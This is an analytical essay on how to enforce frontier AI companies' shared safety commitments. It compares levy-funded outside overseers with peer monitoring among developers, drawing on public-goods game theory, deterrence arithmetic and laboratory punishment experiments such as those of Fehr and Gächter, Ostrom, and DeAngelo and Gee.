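# Enforcing safety commitments among frontier AI developers: levy-funded overseers and peer monitoring

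## Shared safety commitments and the ways to enforce them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, many of them have published safety commitments that state how they will test a model, protect it from theft, report what goes wrong and, in the worst case, stop work on it. These commitments overlap a good deal, and some companies have signed the same text. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and a developer that quietly skipped a test could reach the market ahead of rivals that ran it.

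Proposals for enforcing shared safety commitments tend to favor one of two approaches. An overseer outside the industry could check every developer, with its own inspectors and an income that no developer can cut off. Or the developers could monitor each other, since they know the technology best and lose the most when a rival cheats. Other industries have tried both approaches, and several current proposals for AI combine them.

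### What the developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a shared set of commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. In the extreme case, the companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders check whether it keeps its word.

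The individual policies vary more than the shared text suggests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve cover safeguards on released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine specify when or how often the developer will run evaluations, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. A vague clause counts as much as a strict one in these totals. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR counted.

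Incident reporting is the newer part of these commitments. The Seoul signatories agreed to "work toward information sharing" but set no deadline for reporting failures. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a legal duty to report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. The point at which a developer might have to stop has also been moving earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Such a rule would apply months before there is a product to release, at a stage that outsiders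 ordinarily can't see.

### Why each developer would rather rely on the others

Economists call something a public good when nobody can stop others from benefiting from it, whoever paid for it. Safety among frontier developers is close to a public good. Rivals benefit when one company's caution prevents a catastrophe, and even careful companies suffer if another's haste causes one. A company that benefits without contributing is a free rider, and the temptation to become one is easy to quantify.

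Suppose five developers hold 10 units each. Whatever they contribute to safety doubles in value, and all five share the result equally, including any that contributed nothing. If everyone contributes everything, the 50 units become 100 and each developer receives 20. If one contributes nothing and the other four contribute everything, their 40 units become 80 and each of the five receives 16. The defector also keeps its original 10, so it ends with 26 while the others end with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps its 10.

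Each unit a developer spends on safety becomes two units, which are split equally among the five developers, so the spender gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6. A developer that contributes all ten of its units loses 6. The loss is the same however many others contribute. A developer that cares only about its own earnings therefore contributes nothing. All five reason the same way, so each ends up with 10 units, when each would have had 20 if they had all contributed everything.

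The gain from holding back grows with the number of developers. With *n* developers, it is 10 × (1 − 2/*n*), or about 3.3 for three developers and 8 for ten. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar conclusion from a proper model of the race to build human-level AI. They found that as more firms enter, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises their work.

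The toy game understates the temptation to skimp on safety, because a developer that does so saves money but may also win the race, and the prize could be worth far more than the saving. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two motives for speed in a model of three competing labs. Each lab counts only part of the danger that its own speed adds, which is the free-rider motive, and going faster also improves its odds of commercial leadership. Gan then compared the racing labs with labs under a common rule on speed. The contest for leadership explains about 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk when Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and 44 percent when he assumes a 25 percent chance. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages are not measurements. They do suggest that a fine matched to the testing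 budget a cheater saved would be too small, perhaps by a wide margin.

In another respect, the toy game is too pessimistic, because it assumes that one developer's good behaviour has no effect on what the others find profitable. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals also respond, but only partially. When one lab cuts its research to the level that the common rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound everyone. A lone pledge therefore has some value in these models, but it leaves the company that makes it exposed. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development and gave roughly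 that reason, according to Semafor.

### How large a penalty has to be

Go back to the five developers and add an enforcer. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that somebody discovers a breach and attributes it to the company that committed it. The penalty is *F*. A developer that keeps its promise while the others keep theirs earns 20. One that cheats earns 26 and expects to lose *p* × *F*. Keeping the promise is at least as good when 20 ≥ 26 − *p* × *F*, and rearranging gives

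*p* × *F* ≥ 6.

In general, the probability of detection times the penalty must be at least the gain from cheating. If the gain is 6, the penalty must be at least 60 with a 10 percent chance of detection, 20 with a 30 percent chance, and 10 with a 60 percent chance. Better inspection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment, and vice versa, at least in theory.

The condition assumes that the enforcer never punishes an honest developer. If honest developers also face a 10 percent risk of being wrongly punished, deterrence depends on the difference between that risk and the probability of catching a violator. At 30 percent detection, the penalty then has to rise from 20 to 30.

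It also assumes that the violator can pay. The cheater in the example owns 26 units, so any fine above 26 can't be collected in full, and once the detection probability drops below 6/26, or about 23 percent, no collectable fine deters. Frontier developers are rich, but the harms at issue could exceed what any company owns. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they know they would be "judgment-proof" after one, with too little left for a court to collect. Suspending a model or barring a company from the business partly avoids this problem because these penalties don't depend on how much cash the violator has left, though somebody still has to impose them in time.

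The formula is weakest on timing. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, which is good enough for unpaid taxes because the state can recover them later with interest. But it doesn't prevent a breach by a company that misjudges the odds or wants to be first more than the enforcer supposed. If the harm is irreversible, a later penalty repairs nothing, and it may not deter much beforehand either. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms can keep racing after the expected value of winning has turned negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. A fine due after such an event adds little to a loss the company already expects to share. Thomas concludes that regulation has to act in advance, through evaluations before release and mechanisms for stopping a dangerous system. In the formula, *p* should therefore be the chance of catching a breach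 before the damage occurs.

The last assumption is that detection leads to punishment. Enforcers hesitate because cases are expensive and the violator may be powerful or popular. If the enforcer acts on only half the breaches it finds, the 30 percent chance of detection becomes a 15 percent chance of punishment, and the penalty must double to 40, which the cheater in the example cannot pay. A backstop, meaning an authority that can punish when the first-line enforcer does not, raises that chance again. Some arrangements, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, have no *F* to put in the formula. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any enforcement mechanism for the accord.

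### Who watches, who pays, who chooses, who punishes

The meaning of "independent oversight" depends on who watches the developers, who pays the watcher, who chooses the watcher and who punishes a breach. People often treat these as one question, though the answers can differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators get "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier developers, with offices, badges and company laptops, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. This would let evaluators see much more, but it would not by itself stop a developer from replacing one it found too strict. Anthropic's legislative proposal addresses that risk separately. It would require each developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, presumably apart from the fee the developer pays for the work. A rating and assignment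 system would restrict the developer's choice of evaluator to prevent "evaluator shopping", the search for the most lenient one.

The enforcement designs in this field differ mainly in how they answer the four questions.

| Design | Who watches | Who pays | Who chooses the watcher | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy-funded overseer | An inspecting body outside the developers | All developers through a compulsory charge, or taxpayers | A legislature or government | The overseer, or an agency acting on its findings |
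| Peer monitoring | The other developers | Each developer bears its own costs | The developers themselves | The other developers, if anyone |
| Auditor hired by the audited firm | An outside auditor | The developer under audit | The developer under audit | Nobody, unless a regulator or the public acts on the report |
| Supervised self-regulator | Staff of an industry body | All developers, through compulsory fees | The body's board, under rules a government agency approves | The body, with an agency able to overrule it |

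A levy-funded overseer is a body outside the developers whose funding no single developer can withhold. It need not be a government department. Peer monitoring covers any arrangement in which developers observe, test or report on one another, and possibly punish one another. The auditor hired by the audited firm is familiar from company accounts, and the six companies in the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The supervised self-regulator is a hybrid. The industry runs it and pays for it, membership is compulsory, and a government agency can overrule its rules and penalties. The usual model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The same four questions apply to all the cases that follow, from laboratory games to nuclear plants, so a village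 road project can be compared with an AI company.

Outside inspectors and rival developers face different obstacles to monitoring. Thomas notes that much of what one would need to know about a model's training and testing is either proprietary or known only to the people who did the work. An outside inspector with legal access to the records may still not understand them. A rival's engineers would understand them immediately, which is why no developer wants to hand them over.

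### Where the money comes from

An overseer's position depends on whether it is funded by general taxation, a levy on the industry or a voluntary fee. Under general taxation, a legislature sets the budget, often year by year. Developers cannot withhold the money, but politicians can underfund the overseer, and government pay scales make it hard to hire people whom frontier developers also want. Thomas prefers compulsory fees on developers because the regulator would not depend on annual appropriations from Congress and could pay market wages.

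A levy also charges the companies that create the risk. In the five-developer example, suppose the overseer costs 5 units and each developer must pay 1. If all comply, each ends with 19. A cheater also pays the levy, so the gain from cheating stays at 6 and the deterrence condition doesn't change. The developers would be better off with any levy below 10 each, since without enforcement each ends with only 10. The weakness of a levy is that only a handful of frontier developers would pay it, so the budget could fall sharply if one of them failed or if two or three successfully campaigned for a lower rate.

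If the same payment is voluntary, the arrangement breaks down. A developer that stops paying saves 1 unit and still benefits from whatever protection the others buy, while the remaining four must pay 1.25 units each or accept a weaker overseer. The fee also gives every payer leverage over the overseer, especially when the payer is its only client, as with an auditor hired by the firm it audits.

### Enforcement has its own free riders

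Refusing to pay for the overseer is a form of second-order free riding, which means contributing to the shared good but leaving the cost of enforcement to others. Peer monitoring is especially vulnerable to it. When one of the five developers defects, each of the other four earns 16 instead of 20. Suppose that investigating and punishing the defector would cost 5 units and bring it back into line. The four honest developers would gain 16 between them, well above the cost, but any one of them acting alone would pay 5 to recover its own 4. Even if enforcement cost only 3, which would make acting alone worthwhile, each would prefer that another developer paid for it. A levy avoids this problem by collecting the cost of enforcement before anyone knows who will cheat.

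The levy brings a different risk, capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Even without bribery, inspectors may depend on the developers for information or hope to work for them later, and the developers can lobby the politicians who appoint the overseer's head. Thomas grants that worries about capture of an industry-run body are real, but replies that every regulatory scheme faces them, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of sight. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that every scheme faces them equally. A compulsory levy prevents any one developer from punishing a strict inspector by withholding money, but it doesn't reduce the developers' collective influence. Thomas estimates that an AI self-regulator would have perhaps a dozen members, which would concentrate that influence in very few hands. Peer monitoring has no overseer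 to capture, but it can also become too lenient, because developers that expect to be inspected next have a reason to go easy on each other.

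## Public-goods experiments: punishment by peers and by a paid enforcer

For decades economists have run versions of the five-developer game, which they call a public goods game, in laboratories with students in place of companies. When players cannot punish each other, most usually stop contributing by the end. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which players typically gave 40 to 60 percent of their money in the first rounds. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

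Purely self-interested players would contribute nothing from the start, so people begin more generously than the theory predicts. Fehr and Gächter's explanation is that many players will contribute as long as others do. Without fines, players who discover a free rider can only stop contributing, which also hurts the other contributors. Fines let them punish only the free rider.

### When players can fine each other

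The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues ran an early test. Players in groups of eight drew on a shared resource, like a fishing ground, where each could gain by overusing it but all did better if everyone showed restraint. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that, with no talking and no fines, players who could invest up to 10 tokens a round earned 37 percent of the maximum available to them. Players with 25 tokens could do more damage, and they earned minus 3 percent.

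Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let some groups talk, others fine each other, and a third set talk once and then fine each other. Talking helped even though nothing held the players to what they said. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom said that communication alone led people to overuse the resource less and earn more. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, add that talking is highly effective for coordinating fines, and that coordinated fines waste much less than uncoordinated ones.

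Ostrom's groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and players built up reputations, so fining someone could benefit the punisher later. Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish when they had nothing to gain. They formed groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens a round. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens, as in the five-developer game. In the punishment condition, players then saw what each of the others had given and could buy punishment points against them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The first two points cost 1 token each and later points cost more, so the ten points needed to wipe out a target's earnings cost 30 tokens in total.

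Some groups stayed together for ten rounds while others changed members every round. Everyone knew which round was the last, and the software shuffled the display so that nobody could track a player between rounds. A player who cares only about money would never buy a point in the last round, because nothing comes after it. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody would buy one in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. By that reasoning, the option to punish should have made no difference.

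It made a very large difference. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | Members change every round | Same group throughout |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds, no punishment | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| All rounds, with punishment | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| Final round, no punishment | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Final round, with punishment | 12.3 | 18.2 |

In the stable groups, 82.5 percent of players gave everything in the last round when punishment was allowed. When the same people played without punishment, 53 percent gave nothing in the last round.

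Players also punished harder than deterrence required. In a group where the other three give all their tokens, a free rider earns 44 instead of 32, a gain of 12. One punishment point from each of the other three would cost them 3 tokens in total and take 13.2 from the free rider, more than the gain. Yet in the stable groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average. When a stable group punished someone for giving less than the full amount, that player gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

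In the first round, groups with punishment earned roughly 40 percent less than groups without it. The stable groups were ahead by the fourth round and the changing groups only by the ninth, and in the last round they gained about 20 and 10 percent respectively. Ten rounds may therefore be too short a test. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) extended the game to fifty rounds and found that groups with punishment ended up better off overall, because players rarely had to punish once everyone believed the threat.

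Fehr and Gächter argue that people pay to punish strangers they won't meet again because they are angry. They asked 33 students to imagine having given 16 tokens and then running into the group member who gave 2. The students' median anger rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their later article, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003, first published in 2002), again found that cooperation flourished with punishment and collapsed without it, and identified negative emotions towards defectors as the immediate cause of the punishing. The price of a fine was simpler than in the earlier work, with each unit spent taking three from the target, according to *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on the data.

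### Retaliation, and fines for the wrong people

In Fehr and Gächter's games, players learned how much punishment they had received but not who had imposed it, which prevented most retaliation. Nikiforakis (2008) let players fine those who had fined them, and about a quarter of fines drew a counter-fine. Contributors became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no punishment.

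The five-developer example may explain why such a modest rate of retaliation can do so much damage. When one developer cheats, each honest one loses 4 units. Each unit spent on punishment takes 3 from its target, so an honest developer can cancel the cheater's gain of 6 by spending 2. If the cheater then complies, the punisher recovers its 4 in the next round. But the cheater can also spend 2 to take 6 from the punisher. If the chance of that is above one in three, a developer that punishes alone expects to lose more than it recovers in one round. AI companies would know exactly who had accused them and could retaliate in many ways, from lawsuits to hiring away staff.

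Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found a different failure when they ran the game with students in 16 cities. In some cities players fined only low contributors, but in others they fined high contributors about as much, and in several cities this was enough to cancel the benefit of having punishment. Fining high contributors was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Fehr and Gächter had seen a mild version in Zurich and offered several explanations, including error, a wish to finish ahead of the others, and revenge on whoever the player guessed had fined them earlier.

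Peer punishment also enforces whatever norm a group has. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a version of the game in which contributing was wasteful, so the group would have done best by giving nothing. Players still used fines to enforce the wasteful norm. AI developers could similarly settle on a low standard of testing and then pressure any company that tests more, because its caution makes the rest look careless. No experiment with companies has shown this, but nothing in peer punishment itself would prevent it. Markussen and colleagues, reviewing the experiments on misdirected and retaliatory fines, conclude that the chance to punish often fails to improve cooperation and may make groups poorer.

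### Paying the enforcer in advance

Players can instead pay someone else to punish. In pool punishment, they put money into a fund before they know who will cheat, and the fund fines the cheaters. Perc (2012) notes in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* that the first public goods experiment with punishment used a pool. Yamagishi ran it in 1986, and players could voluntarily support a fund that fined the group's lowest contributor.

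Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, describe how peer punishment differs from a punishment fund. Peer punishers see who has cheated before paying to punish each offender, so they pay nothing in a round without cheating. A fund costs the same however many people it punishes, like a sheriff's salary. Peer punishment can also be an angry reaction, whereas a fund takes planning.

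Sigmund and colleagues compared the two kinds of punishment in a mathematical model published in 2010. Players tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than reason strategically, and the question is which behaviour spreads. Some contribute to the public good and leave the punishing to others, some free ride, some punish as peers, and some pay into a punishment pool. Others, called loners, stay out of the game and receive a small but safe income.

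The outcome depends on whether the group punishes second-order free riders, who contribute to the public good but not to punishment. If they go unpunished, peer punishment prevails and the pool disappears. If the group fines them too, the pool replaces peer punishment and remains stable, but everyone earns less than under peer punishment because the fund costs money even when nobody cheats.

### Why a voluntary fund unravels

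Suppose all five developers keep their safety promises and each chooses to pay 1 unit into a fund. Every unit in the fund adds 3 to the fine on any developer that cheats. Each developer ends the round with 19 units, the 20 from mutual cooperation minus its payment. Nobody wants to cheat, because a cheater would be fined 12 from the other four developers' payments.

Then one developer stops paying but keeps its safety promises. It ends with 20, while the other four still have 19. Safety doesn't suffer, because the remaining payments still fund a fine well above the gain from cheating. The saving looks harmless, so a second developer stops paying, and then a third. With two payers left, a non-payer that cheats would face a fine of 6, exactly what it would gain. When one of those two stops, the fine drops to 3 and cheating becomes profitable. The last payer's money no longer deters cheating,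 so it stops paying too, and all five end up back at 10.

A bigger fine for cheating only delays this, because it gives nobody a reason to keep paying into the fund while others do. The group needs a penalty for not paying. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, work out how large it must be. Let *n* be the number of players, *c* the payment into the fund and *r* the fine that each unit in the fund adds. Let *k* be the share of the full fine that falls on a player who contributes to the public good but not to the fund. If everyone else is paying, this player saves *c* and loses *k* × *r* × *c* × (*n* − 1). Paying is the better choice when the loss exceeds the saving, which simplifies to

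*k* × *r* × (*n* − 1) > 1.

With five developers and *r* = 3, *k* must be more than one twelfth, which means the penalty for withholding a payment of 1 unit must be slightly more than 1 unit. If *k* is zero, the condition fails however large *r* is.

Perc found the same threshold in a computer simulation where players sit on a grid and copy neighbours who do better. Paying into the fund costs 1, and non-payers face half the fine that cheaters face. When the full fine was 1.99, so that non-payers lost just under 1, the non-payers drove out the payers, but at 2.01 the payers drove out the non-payers. In some of the simulations the fund stayed solvent with as many as half of the players cheating, but it collapsed with even a tiny fraction of non-payers.

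Peer punishment creates a further problem, because someone must also punish those who fail to punish non-contributors. *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) describes how peer enforcement can decay even after complete success. Once everyone contributes, nobody needs to punish, so players who would punish look the same as those who wouldn't. The number of willing punishers can then fall unnoticed until a cheater appears and goes unpunished. A punishment fund avoids this because anyone can see who has paid into it before the game begins, and the fund can fine both those who don't pay into it and those who don't contribute to the public good.

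There are two reasons to doubt that the collapse is inevitable. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, show that a pool can survive without fines for non-payers if players deal only with their neighbours, because payers then form clusters and protect each other. This is little help to frontier developers, who are few and all exposed to each other's mistakes. The second reason, which carries more weight here, is that real companies can look ahead. When only two payers remain, each might keep paying because it can see that leaving would let the other developers start cheating. But all five would rather be among the three that don't pay, and the model has no way to settle which three those will be.

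Starting a fund is difficult too. If one developer pays 1 unit while the other four cheat, the fund can fine each cheater only 3. Each gains 6 by cheating, so the fine doesn't deter them. In the model by Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, a population in which everyone pays is stable. But when participation is compulsory, a population in which everyone cheats is also stable, and a few willing payers can't get the rest to pay. Their solution is to offer temporary rewards to those who pay.

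A compulsory levy solves both problems. Everyone pays from the first day, so nobody has to go first. A developer that withholds its payment is evading a legal debt, and the state already has penalties for that. The fine for cheating can also be slightly smaller, because a cheater gains only 6 units under a levy. In a voluntary fund, it would probably also keep its 1-unit payment and gain 7.

The levy moves the job of punishing non-payers to tax collectors and courts, which must be willing to pursue a very large company. It also works only where the law applies. The model requires that a player earn more by taking part and paying than by staying out. A developer that could move its training runs to a country without the levy would make the same comparison.

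### What people choose when they can pick

Most people are reluctant to adopt peer punishment at first, but experience changes their minds. Markussen and colleagues cite two experiments (Botelho and colleagues, 2005; Sutter and colleagues, 2010) in which most participants rejected it when given the choice. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players move between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Most began in the group without sanctions, but by the end nearly everyone had moved to the group with them, where contributions were high.

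Traulsen and colleagues offered players both kinds of punishment together. In each round, members of a group of five could contribute €0.50 to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out, or stay out for a fixed €0.40. Fining a peer cost €0.50 and took €1 from the target. Players could instead pay €0.50 beforehand to the "police", and each payment took €1 from every free rider. Players who contributed without paying for punishment went unpunished for the first ten rounds, but faced the same fine as free riders for the next fifteen.

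In the first ten rounds, players made little use of either method. With fines for non-payers, a majority of the group paid for the police in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment fell almost to zero. The model of Sigmund and colleagues predicts this shift. Zhang and colleagues (2014) tested the same model with a related game and confirmed that players formed a pool only when non-payers faced punishment, though peer punishment persisted more than the model predicted.

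The stability lowered earnings. Full cooperation with no spending on enforcement would have paid each player €1.05 a round. In groups that had only the police option, average earnings fell by roughly a third, to about €0.51, after the fines for non-payers began. Traulsen and colleagues say that these groups would have done better to abandon the police and go back to punishing each other, but any player who stopped paying while the others continued would be fined. The loss was partly due to the experiment's design. A payment to the police cost as much as a contribution to the public good and used up nearly half of what cooperation could yield. The experimenters kept the payment high on purpose, to test whether people would choose the stable arrangement over the profitable one.

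Markussen and colleagues had groups vote several times between pairs of options drawn from formal sanctions, peer punishment and no sanctions. They set the fixed cost of formal sanctions at either 10 or 40 percent of the gain from full cooperation. In half of the treatments, the formal fine exceeded what a player kept by withholding a unit, which was enough to deter a selfish player. In the other half, it was too small to do so.

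In the five-developer game, full cooperation is worth 10 units to each developer, so a levy of 1 each corresponds to the experiment's cheap version (10 percent) and a levy of 4 each to its expensive one (40 percent). In theory the developers should accept either levy. In the experiment, most groups of students adopted deterrent formal sanctions at 10 percent, but at 40 percent most preferred to punish each other. The size of the levy mattered at least as much as whether the fine was a deterrent.

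The expensive enforcer lost partly because peer punishment worked better than theory predicts. Many players paid to punish others, mostly free riders. Even in the treatment with cheap and effective formal sanctions, a substantial number of groups had switched to peer punishment by their last vote. Players whose peers had fined them for contributing were more likely to want a formal system. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2015) then let players design the formal fines. Formal sanctions were popular and efficient when they had no fixed cost, but when they had one, peer punishment was again more popular and did better.

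Markussen and colleagues also found that peer punishment worked better when the group had voted for it than when the experimenter imposed it, and they saw signs of the same effect for formal fines too small to deter. A levy that developers had publicly supported might therefore work better than an identical one imposed over their objections, at least while its penalties are weak.

### What the two designs cost

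With a price of 1 to 3, peers spend 2 units to cancel one cheater's gain of 6. A levy of 1 unit from each of the five developers costs 5 in every round, whatever happens. The two are equal when

2 × (cheaters per round) = 5,

which gives 2.5 cheaters per round. Peer punishment is cheaper with up to two cheaters and the levy is cheaper with three or more. By the time three developers out of five are cheating, though, the commitment has more or less failed. If enforcement spending were all that mattered, peers would win in any industry where enforcement was working.

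This comparison leaves out the harm that cheating does. One cheater reduces the five developers' combined earnings from 100 units to 90, and punishment by peers afterwards doesn't recover those 10 units. Each cheater therefore costs the group 12 units, 10 in lost safety and 2 in enforcement. An overseer that deters everyone costs 5 units a round, so the break-even point is now 5/12, or about 0.42 cheaters per round. Peer punishment is cheaper only if cheating stays below that rate.

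The 0.42 figure makes the levy look better than it would be in practice, because no real overseer deters everyone, and the 2.5 figure also makes peer punishment look too good. The gap between them still shows that the enforcer's budget matters much less than how many breaches each design prevents. A system that is cheaper to run soon costs more overall if it allows a few extra breaches. If safety failures can cause more damage than the 10 units in the example, the break-even point falls further.

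Peer punishment has other costs that the simple sum leaves out. If the cheater retaliates, it spends 2 and destroys another 6. Peers may also fail to share the work. Under Fehr and Gächter's rising prices, wiping out a free rider's earnings cost one player acting alone 30 tokens, while three players splitting the ten points as evenly as possible would have paid 14 between them. The players could not talk to each other to arrange such a split. However, a real overseer could use fines to reduce the levy, whereas no one receives the fines in the laboratory. Neither sum includes the cost of finding out who cheated, because the experimenters supplied that information for free.

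### From students to companies

Perc, Jordan and colleagues note in their review, *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), that the participants in these experiments are usually undergraduates. They play anonymously for small sums. Fehr and Gächter's 112 students earned an average of $34 for about two hours. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017), a later study of pool punishment, recruited 288 undergraduates in Japan. The 16-city results show that even students behave very differently from one place to another, so it would be rash to assume that AI companies resemble the average student. The temptation to free ride is also much weaker in the experiments. A player could gain at most 12 tokens by free riding in one of Fehr and Gächter's rounds, while a frontier developer might believe that skipping a test will win it the market.

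If Fehr and Gächter are right, peer punishment works in the laboratory because people get angry and act on it even when it costs them money. Companies are less likely to behave this way, because a decision to punish a rival goes through lawyers, executives and perhaps investors, who will ask what the company gets out of it. Employees may be furious about a competitor's recklessness, but they don't control the budget. This weakens the case for peer monitoring more than the case for a levy, since paid inspectors don't need to be angry to do their job.

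Players in these games also start with the same money and the same power to fine. Frontier developers are unequal in both respects, and some buy computing power from a competitor or have a competitor as an investor. A small developer that accused a large one could lose far more than the 6 units in the retaliation example. Peer punishment is therefore probably riskier for the punisher in this industry than in these experiments.

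After every round in Fehr and Gächter's punishment games, players saw exactly what each group member had contributed. No comparable record exists for AI safety. Outsiders can see that a developer published an evaluation, but they can't easily tell whether the developer ran it seriously. Traulsen and colleagues list good information as a condition for peer punishment to work. An overseer would need it just as much, and the experiments don't show which design would get better information.

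Groups in the experiments could also recover from early mistakes. Fehr and Gächter's stable groups were worse off than groups without punishment for three rounds, while they established that free riders would be punished. Developers can't count on learning by trial and error in this way if a single breach can cause a catastrophe. The results also provide little evidence about a developer that thinks it is about to win the race and so has no future rounds to worry about. The students kept contributing in a round they knew was the last, but they had no more to gain from defecting in it than in earlier rounds.

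Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favorable to peer monitoring than these doubts suggest. Ostrom cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmers running crude systems of mud, timber and stone got better harvests than national agencies did with modern concrete and iron. The farmers' livelihoods were at stake, and they policed each other for modest rewards. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work says that monitoring and enforcement work better when done by insiders than by outsiders.

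They also had advantages that AI developers mostly lack. Ostrom found that successful groups tend to admit people who live permanently nearby and have a long-term stake in the resource, and that they choose rules that are easy to monitor. A farmer can see whether a neighbour has taken water out of turn. Frontier developers are few and know each other well, but a rival's training run is much harder to observe than a neighbour's water use. Even for forests and fisheries, Ostrom argued for overlapping layers of authority, in which users make and enforce most of the rules while larger bodies settle disputes and monitor how well the local systems perform.

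## Experiments in which cheating must first be detected

In the experiments described so far, players learned everyone else's contributions for free and without error. In DeAngelo and Gee's *Peers or Police?* (2018), players had to pay to find out. The study is the most direct laboratory comparison of peer monitoring with a shared overseer.

In the experiment, 272 students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each player had 5 tokens a round. Players earned $2 for each token they kept, and each token contributed paid $1 to all four group members. In a round, each player earned $20 if everyone contributed everything and $10 if nobody contributed.

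Each player also had a dollar that could go towards detection. Under peer detection, the dollar paid for a check on the player's right-hand neighbour. Under group detection, the four dollars together paid for a kind of police force that checked everybody and showed the whole group what it found. Either kind of check had a two-in-three chance of exposing a player who held something back. Players could fine only someone they had caught, and each dollar spent took $3 from the target. In some groups players could fine only their neighbour, while in others all fines fell on the lowest contributor caught.

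In half of the groups, the experimenters took the dollar automatically, much like a levy. In the other half, players could keep it, but if any of the four refused to pledge, there was no police force and the others got their money back. Groups could decide whether to fund the arrangement they had, but they couldn't switch to the other. The table averages over the two kinds of fine.

| | Tokens contributed (of 5) | Players observed (of 4) | Earnings per round |
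|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory payment, group detection | 2.7 | 2.4 | $13.85 |
| Compulsory payment, peer detection | 2.6 | 2.5 | $13.67 |
| Optional payment, group detection | 1.7 | 0.02 | $14.41 |
| Optional payment, peer detection | 2.7 | 0.9 | $14.88 |

When payment was compulsory, the police force and peer detection worked about equally well. When payment was optional, groups set up the police force in only 1 of 160 rounds, and contributions were 35 percent lower than under optional peer detection. The published version, *Peers or police?* (DeAngelo and Gee 2020), reports that contributions under group monitoring fall by 44 percent when it becomes optional, while peer monitoring works about as well either way.

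Free riders were the least willing to pledge money for the police, who would have caught them too. Under peer detection, they paid to watch a neighbour about as often as generous players did. Doing so couldn't expose them, and a fine might make the neighbour contribute more.

The unanimity rule was also a large part of why the police were so rare. Players pledged for the police 34 percent of the time, more often than they paid to watch a neighbour (26 percent). But if four players each pledge independently at that rate, all four pledge only about 1 percent of the time. In a pilot that required three pledges out of four, the share of players pledging fell from 27 to 14 percent, though the difference was statistically weak. DeAngelo and Gee infer that a looser rule would have made the police even rarer. That doesn't quite follow, because fewer pledges would also have been enough. At 14 percent,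 three or more of the four would pledge about 1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for all four at 27 percent, so the police would hardly ever have existed under either rule.

These results support making the payment compulsory, because cheaters then can't block oversight by refusing to pay. They don't show that an overseer works better than peers who are willing to monitor each other. Players who could choose whether to watch their neighbours kept contributions just as high with little more than a third of the observations.

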